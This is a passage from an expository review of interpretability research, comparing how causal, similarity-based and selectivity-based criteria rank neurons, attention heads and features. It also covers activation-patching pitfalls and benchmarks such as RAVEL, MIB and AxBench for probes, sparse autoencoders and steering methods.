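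|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedicine | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 chosen neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the regression left out. An agreement of 0.47 between two lists of ten neurons means they share about six.

The low overlap with the L2 ranking is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that the L2 ranking is correct. If ten neurons carry the same signal, an L2 penalty gives each about a tenth of the weight, so a neuron with a weaker but different signal can rank above all ten. The percentages are also based on very few neurons, since 25% is two out of eight.

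The neurons still predicted hallucinations. For Gemma, the regression ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 97% of the time for biomedicine, 81% for trivia and 63% for web searches, where guessing would score 50%. A regression trained on trivia also scored 87% on biomedicine. The regressions trained on biomedicine and on web searches had no neurons in common, but each predicted hallucinations on the other's dataset better than chance. Many neurons therefore carry the signal, and different short lists can capture it.

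The causal evidence is weaker. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond that of random neurons, but the difference was only one percentage point, and their significance test compared the result with no intervention. Doubling the chosen neurons' activity also lowered accuracy. The researchers didn't check whether the changes harmed the model's general abilities.

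The original claim can still support a hallucination detector with very few neurons, and perhaps a small causal effect of those neurons as a group. It doesn't show that hallucination depends on these neurons in particular. The best candidate for a special role is a neuron in layer 16, which the regression selected for both trivia and biomedicine in Gemma and again for biomedicine in the medical model. Cavus and colleagues have not yet tested removing it alone.

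## Heads chosen by intervention and heads chosen by similarity

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "hot → cold" and "big → small", it completes "clean →" with "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning, and several groups have searched for the attention heads responsible for it. Some ranked heads by how much intervening on a head changes the answer. Others ranked them by how similar each head's outputs are on similar tasks, or by where each head attends. These rankings share few of their top heads.

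### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) scored the same heads in two ways. They studied two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format.

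Their causal score was the average indirect effect. They corrupted a prompt by mismatching its examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts of the same kind, and measured

*P*(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − *P*(right answer),

averaged over all prompts and formats. The heads that raise the probability most are function-vector heads. The sum of their outputs is a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

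Opiełka and colleagues computed the similarity score with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared this with a reference table that contained 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others, regardless of format. A head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables. They call the top-scoring heads concept-vector heads.

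This score penalises heads that represent format as well as concept. The reference contains only ones and zeros, so if all the similarities differ, the highest possible score is about 0.60. A head that sorted prompts by format alone would score about 0. A head that gave each of the 21 combinations its own unrelated pattern would score about 0.20, although its output would always identify the relation. The causal score does not penalise heads for representing format, because the replacement comes from prompts in the same format.

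The table shows how many heads the two rankings share, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 28 (10) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 6 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 39 (13) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 13 (2) |

The two scores rank different heads at the top, but their top 100 heads overlap three to seven times as much as they would by chance. Some of this overlap may arise because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers.

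In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors were similar for prompts in the same type of format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. Concept vectors grouped prompts by relation, though they still differed somewhat by format.

Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors contain no linearly accessible version of the concept that all formats share. Low cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because a later layer could still read a shared component that is too small to raise the similarity much. If two vectors of equal length share a component that makes up 5% of each vector's squared length and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is only 0.05.

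Their own control suggests that something does carry over between formats. To check whether the causal score favoured format-specific heads, they patched activations from one format into corrupted prompts in another. Patching the best head from multiple-choice into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. In each of the six pairings of formats, one to four of the top five heads were among the original top five function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept-vector heads. The two pairings that patched open-ended activations into multiple-choice prompts provide little evidence, because even the best head raised the probability by only one or two points.

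### Steering with each set of heads

Opiełka and colleagues also added the vectors to the models' activations. Their test prompts contained three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a new word. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the new word. The researchers wanted to make them apply the first relation instead.

For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which continuations rose most in probability when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

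| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French function vector pushed the model towards what are probably the first letters of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice function vector made it start an answer such as "(b)". Function vectors therefore encode the form of the answer as well as the relation. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects, but they depended less on the original format. The example is favourable because the researchers had used antonym prompts to choose the intervention strength and the number of heads.

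Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a task that is already present, and the causal score would miss a head that does this. Suppose one head supplies a task signal *f*, another amplifies it by an amount *c*, and the evidence for the right answer is

*s* = *f* × (1 + *c*).

On a corrupted prompt, *f* is 0, so restoring *c* has no effect and the amplifying head scores zero. On an intact prompt where *f* and *c* are both 1, removing the amplifier cuts *s* from 2 to 1. Opiełka and colleagues concluded that concept-vector heads don't appear to drive behaviour in these tasks, but their patching test could not have detected an amplifier.

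### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Much of the same team later removed heads instead of restoring them. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), 17 models completed abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word and the answer is B. People had done the same task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity.

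The study also gave each head a third score, based on resemblance to the brain. The eight patterns form 28 pairs, and a head's brain score is the correlation across those pairs between differences in brain activity and differences in the head's output. This score had almost no relation to the causal score, with an average correlation of 0.02 across heads. Its correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, and was positive in every Llama model.

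Pinier and colleagues then zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

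The 20.7 points show that models can depend on heads with high concept scores, which qualifies the team's earlier conclusion. But 19.5% of the heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama is about 1,000 heads, far more than the top 20. A list of concept heads that long probably includes many that also have high causal scores. Pinier and colleagues didn't exclude these heads, so part of the damage may come from removing them.

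Noise could explain some of the brain score's weak results. Even if the 28 comparisons were independent, about 17 of 5,120 unrelated heads would show a correlation above 0.5 by chance. The brain data may therefore contain more information about useful heads than this ranking recovered.

One group of heads with high brain scores paid most attention to the symbol that appeared only once, where people also tended to look. The match with human gaze was positive in all 17 models. Yet removing the heads most similar to this group first usually did less damage than removing heads at random. In five of the eight patterns, the unique symbol was also the answer, so it is unclear whether people looked at it because it appeared only once or because it was the answer.

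### Induction heads

The best-known explanation of in-context learning started from attention patterns. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head helps predict "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined these heads by this copying behaviour, then argued that they contribute heavily to in-context learning in general.

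In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To get a head's induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. They then measured how much attention the head paid from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy. Their function-vector score was an average indirect effect like the one above.

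The induction heads were the top 2% of heads by induction score, and the function-vector heads were the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads could therefore do damage because some of them also acted as function-vector heads.

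Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of the two kinds of heads by removing each kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt accuracy on few-shot tasks (tasks taught by a handful of examples) about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads this way still hurt accuracy severely.

Part of the function-vector heads' advantage over induction heads comes from how the heads were chosen. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, and the test measured few-shot accuracy, whereas the induction score involves no few-shot task. Using different tasks for choosing and testing rules out simple overfitting, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

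Which heads mattered more depended on how in-context learning was measured. The 2022 study had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two groups of researchers had used the term "in-context learning" for different measurements, which Yin and Steinhardt consider the main reason the groups reached different conclusions.

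The two kinds of head are also related through training. In a family of models with saved checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training.

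Some heads may carry out a more abstract kind of induction. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B sequences that followed the rule ABA or ABB, with random words in each position. They looked for heads that carry the rule without the words. Shortened to one example, two of their prompts would look like this:

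- "cat dog cat, sun map" follows ABA, so the next word is "sun".
- "dog cat cat, map sun" follows ABB, so the next word is also "sun".

If a head in the second prompt carries only the answer, copying its output into the first prompt changes nothing. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the model should complete that prompt with "map". Yang and colleagues call the heads that passed this test at the end of the prompt symbolic induction heads.

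Across all heads, this causal score correlated at only 0.13 with the standard induction score, but at 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are disjoint sets, and that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. A correlation over all heads can't quite establish either claim, because most heads score near zero on all of these measures and the few high scorers determine the result. The two scores that correlate highly are also both patching scores that measure effects on the answer, so some agreement is to be expected.

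### Class-selective units in image networks

The same disagreement came up earlier in research on image networks. Many networks that sort images into classes contain units that respond mainly to one class, and researchers often presented such units as explanations of how a network works. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on them. Their selectivity index is

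(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over the others. If each value of *x* in the example with four imaginary units were a class, unit B would score 1, the two-peaked unit M 0.78 and the ramp R 0.39.

Units were set to zero one at a time. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relation came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. Mutual information predicted the damage no better than selectivity did.

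Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that the effect of removing a unit depended on whether accuracy was measured overall or per class. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

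Selectivity still failed to predict the loss of overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it was a good predictor of the largest loss for any single class. This reconciles much of the evidence from networks with many classes. The explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

Removing units one at a time also misses redundant ones. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a study that removed several units together found selectivity mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided removal altogether by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity:

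loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selective units. In one network, this lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, it cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

The penalty could have just moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear mixture in each layer. The mixture's selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Their experiments show that networks can learn the task with much less selectivity. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, though, because a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently.

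Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later followed a larger image network through training. Selectivity rose sharply everywhere in the first few passes through the data, then dropped in the early and middle layers. In most of those layers, removing selective units did the most damage during the early phase, but in the final block of layers, selective units remained important throughout training. Penalising selectivity from the beginning impaired learning, while penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

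### Corruption methods and output measures

Causal scores also involve choices, such as how to corrupt the prompt in activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher can add random noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" or replace them with "Colosseum". In both cases, the researcher then restores one component's original activation and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely.

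Earlier work using noise had found a clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which suggested that the model recalls facts there. The peak almost disappeared when replacement was used instead. Across several versions of the test, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Patching between prompts and adding noise can identify different components. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a component that represents only this has the same activation on both prompts, and patching that activation from one prompt into the other has no effect. Noise can also destroy information that the prompts share, so adding it can reveal the component's effect. But noise can disrupt the network in ways that no ordinary text would.

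Zhang and Nanda found an example of such disruption in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One head normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. When noise was added, that head seemed to make the model worse, because its usual attention pattern had largely vanished. For this reason, they recommend using replacement instead of noise.

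The output measure also affects how important a head appears. A logit is the score a model gives to a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. If only two answers are possible and *d* is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). Suppose *d* is −4 on the corrupted prompt, which gives a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a helpful head raises *d* by 2, and restoring a harmful head lowers it by 2. These effects are equally large in logits, but the helpful head adds 10.1 percentage points to the probability and the harmful one subtracts only 1.6, because the probability was already near zero.

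Rankings by probability can therefore miss components that work against the right answer. With replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected one of two known heads of this kind using probability and both using the logit difference, the measure they recommend. But neither measure detected more than one of the three heads known to copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit takes closer manual inspection and more targeted patching.

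### Dormant pathways

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Some search for the direction by gradient descent, training it so that patching it changes the output as much as possible in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the model doesn't use.

Suppose a component holds two numbers, *d* and *m*. *d* is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses *d*. Changing *m* would change the output, but *m* is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. In ordinary use, this component does not help the network distinguish A from B.

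Patching from A into B along a direction **v** of length 1 gives

*b*′ = *b* + (**v** · *a* − **v** · *b*) **v**,

where *a* and *b* are the component's activations on the two prompts. Take **v** = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two directions. The activations are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0), so **v** · *a* − **v** · *b* is √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch moves *m* from 0 to 1, a value *m* never takes on either prompt, and the output changes as though the component had carried the information. If the angle between **v** and the disconnected direction is θ, the patch moves *m* by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect would therefore choose this misleading direction.

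In GPT-2, the middle of each MLP layer, where the neurons are, is four times as wide as the layer's output, so at least three quarters of the independent directions there are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what follows. Makelov and colleagues found an illusory direction in such a layer on the "John and Mary" task. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the same mechanism lets researchers successfully edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

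This interpretation is disputed, because the example is also consistent with the component containing two active signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely that so many layers would contain such pairs. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That would be reasonable for someone who wants to control a model's output, but it doesn't help much with finding out how the model normally produces that output.

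One simple check is to patch the whole component, which in the example turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. Another is to remove the disconnected part of **v** and patch along what remains, the direction of *m*, which also changes nothing because *m* is the same on both prompts. Neither check settles every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. Looking for unusually large edits doesn't help either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations.

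Makelov and colleagues recommend supporting a patching result with independent evidence about where the information comes from and which later components read it. They also think the illusion is less likely when patching the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even without a dormant pathway, a causal test may support more than one explanation. A common standard for a circuit is that it should perform the task alone and contain no unnecessary parts. The earlier network with two copies of unit B outputs yes if either copy is active, so each copy alone meets this standard. Two researchers could therefore report circuits that share no units, and both circuits would pass. Reporting every minimal circuit would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the network.

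Researchers can also agree on the units and disagree about which algorithm the network uses. To test an algorithm, they match each of its intermediate variables to some part of the network's activity. They then swap the value of one variable between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. Whether the algorithm passes depends on what kinds of matching they allow.

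Suppose the network decides whether *x* is above 5 by checking whether unit R is above 0.5. Someone proposes a needlessly complicated algorithm with two yes-or-no variables:

1. *p* is yes if *x* is odd.
2. *q* is yes if exactly one of "*x* is odd" and "*x* is above 5" is true.
3. The output is yes if exactly one of *p* and *q* is yes.

The algorithm always gives the right answer, but the network never calculates whether *x* is odd. Now allow any matching between R's activity and the two variables, including a lookup table. Each combination of *p* and *q* corresponds to certain values of *x*:

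| *p* | *q* | Values of *x* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2, 4 | no |
| yes | no | 7, 9 | yes |
| no | yes | 6, 8 | yes |
| yes | yes | 1, 3, 5 | no |

To test *p*, take *x* = 2, where both variables are no, and swap in the value of *p* from *x* = 3, which is yes. The algorithm now outputs yes. The lookup table maps "*p* yes, *q* no" to R's activity for 7, and the network also outputs yes. The two outputs match for every possible swap, so the false algorithm passes the test.

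A lookup table can match a network to an algorithm whenever the network's activations distinguish the inputs and, for every combination of the algorithm's variables, some activation produces the required output. Large networks often meet the first condition, and a flexible enough matching method can usually exploit it. Testing on inputs not used to build the match makes a spurious match harder to achieve, because the table has no entries for them. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network shows how much of the success comes from the matching itself.

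A stronger remedy is to allow only simple matchings, such as a threshold on one direction. A single threshold can't split R's activity into odd and even values, so this rule would reject the false algorithm. But it would also reject a true account of a network that encoded a variable by whether activity fell in the middle of a line. A causal test with this rule can therefore miss some of the same codes that a linear probe misses.

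## Benchmarks that score the criteria side by side

Most of the comparisons so far involve two criteria and one network. A benchmark fixes the models, the data and the score in advance, so it can compare many methods on the same terms. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 compare probes, PCA, sparse autoencoders and methods trained on interventions. How these methods rank depends on what the benchmark measures.

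### Isolating one attribute by intervention

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one fact about something and no others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a candidate feature for a city's continent, *RAVEL* gives Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should then answer "Asia". After the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

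The Cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

Two of the methods learn from interventions. Differential binary masking learns which neurons to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a group of directions to swap. Both train the swap to produce the intended answer, and their multi-task versions also train it to leave the other attributes unchanged. For PCA and the sparse autoencoder, a linear classifier picks the features that best predict the attribute.

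| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The method whose training objective is closest to the score ranks highest. A method that changed nothing would average about 50, with a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score of 100, so 50 is effectively the baseline. On new entities, only the methods trained on interventions beat it.

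The sparse autoencoder had two disadvantages. Swapping its features requires rebuilding the activation from the dictionary, and any rebuilding error can change the answer. Its features were also selected with a classifier, while the neurons for the mask were selected with interventions, so the table compares selection methods as much as it compares the units.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), removed the second handicap by training the same kind of mask on neurons, principal components and dictionary features. The researchers proposed a simple algorithm for each task, swapped one of its variables between two inputs, and measured how often the model's answer matched the algorithm's. In 17 + 25, for example, the algorithm carries a one. Replacing that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer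 from 42 to 32.

The table gives the percentage of matching answers for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer. The first variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

| Method | Answer position | City's continent | City's country | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 64 | 65 |
| Mask over neurons | 73 | 80 | 59 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 56 |
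| Mask over dictionary features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Swapping the whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 45 |

With the selection method held constant, dictionary features did no better than plain neurons. DAS had an advantage because it used the target variable to build its directions, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods.

In Gemma 2 2B, every method scored near chance on the variable for the carried 1 in addition. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may lack this variable or store it non-linearly. The first explanation would fit the evidence that some models add numbers by combining angles on circles, which may not require carrying.

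In a follow-up competition, non-linear versions of DAS scored higher. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best-layer score in Llama rose from 64 to 79 for a city's country and from 83 to 89 for its continent. They warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as the lookup table did in the earlier example with unit R. The simpler of the two entries, which added only one S-shaped function, did about as well as the more flexible one. That makes pure memorisation less likely, but the competition included no control to rule it out.

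Another part of MIB, which tests methods for finding circuits, shows how much it helps when the search resembles the test. The test replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt. The score is the difference between how strongly the circuit and the full model favor the right answer, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where 0 is perfect. On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, a gradient-based search scored 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement and 0.29 when it replaced activations with their averages. Random circuits scored 0.75.

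Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always beat estimating it. On the same task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, worse than the 0.01 scored by one of the gradient-based estimates. Mueller and colleagues partly attribute this to running the slow exact method on fewer examples. They also note that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

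### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored the same methods on detection and steering. Detection means telling whether a text contains a concept. Steering means pushing the model's activations along a direction while it generates text, so that the concept appears in the output. The benchmark used two sizes of Gemma 2, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer, taken from automatic descriptions of dictionary features. A language model wrote the example texts.

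The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant response that never mentions the concept scores 0.

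The table averages over the four layers and ranks the nine methods used for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 is a direction that the researchers trained for both tasks together. LAT applies PCA to differences between pairs of activations.

| Method | Detection | Rank | Steering | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 1 | 0.239 | 3 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 2 | 0.098 | 8 |
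| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 3 | 0.543 | 2 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 5 | 0.157 | 5 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 6 | 0.026 | 9 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 7 | 0.127 | 6 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 8 | 0.165 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 9 | 0.105 | 7 |

The linear probe falls from second place to eighth. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.33.

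A direction that detects a concept well can be bad for steering, as in the earlier example of a count mixed with an unrelated signal. Suppose the two units hold *c* + *n* and *n*, where *c* is now the concept and *n* the unrelated signal. The best probe's direction is then (1, −1), and the difference in means is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises *c* by 1 and doesn't change *n*. Adding (1, −1) raises *c* by 2 but also lowers *n* by 1, which could harm the text if *n* matters for something else. This can't fully explain the AxBench results, because the probe in the example would also detect the concept better than the difference in means, while in AxBench the two detected concepts equally well.

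Wu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing features from the same dictionary. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept in training examples, instead of by their descriptions, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

The supervised steering vector was trained to make the model produce texts containing the concept, yet it ranked last at steering, so training on the output does not by itself ensure good steering. The poor result may be partly because training used the vector at a single strength, while the test rescaled it.

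The detection scores also call for some caution, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost as high as the best dictionary features. Vocabulary alone may be enough for much of the task.

### Choosing dictionary features by input or by output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench tested the wrong dictionary features. To compute a feature's input score, the paper lists the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that the feature's direction most directly promotes in the output. The score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list.

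For the output score, they turn the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens and probability *p*, the score is approximately

(1 − *r*/*V*) · *p*.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were concentrated in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

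One feature in layer 8 was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to a suitable strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. A search by top-activating examples would have favoured the first feature.

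On AxBench, dropping every feature with an output score below 0.1 raised the steering score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Only the selection of features changed, not the dictionary.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the original benchmark's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run already scored much higher, and the filter multiplied that run's score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. These results are therefore good evidence about which features steer well, but weaker evidence that dictionaries match methods that have to handle any concept.

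Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined the two kinds of selection in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each dictionary feature with the tag, such as "baseball", that its activity best predicted. They then removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still did better.

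Features chosen only by how well their activity matched the tags were also surprisingly good at producing the tagged concept. Selecting features by input may therefore work better with reliable labels than with automatic descriptions.

Other work suggests that the best feature is often not a single dictionary entry. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features with directions close to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, which would make sense if the dictionary had split one concept among several entries.

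Passing an output test doesn't guarantee that a feature will be easy to use either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranked features by how much more often they fired on task prompts than on neutral ones, kept the top 300, and discarded those that barely changed the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested.

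### Factoring the activity of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is only one way to find features without labels. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. Put the activity of a layer's neurons in a table *A*, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The method approximates it as

*A* ≈ *ZY*, with every entry of *Y* ≥ 0.

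Each column of *Z* is a feature, a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each column of *Y* lists how strongly each feature is present in one input. The weights in *Z* may be negative because neuron activity can be negative, as the 2025 version of the paper explains.

The features found by Shafran and colleagues steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than both sparse autoencoders and the difference in means. They argue that sparse autoencoders do poorly in causal tests because their training isn't explicitly tied to the model's computations, whereas the new features are groups of neurons that the model already uses. They also found that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the method as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations and say that systematic large comparisons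 are still scarce.

Matrix factorisation has its own built-in bias towards features of a certain shape. On a circle, three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point exactly if each has activity (2/3)(1 + cos δ), where δ is the angle between the point and the feature's direction. The activity of each feature then has a single broad peak. Finding such features with this method would not show that the network divides the circle into three.

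### Known concepts and unknown ones

All three benchmarks begin with a list of concepts or variables. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, though the concept may be familiar once someone finds it.

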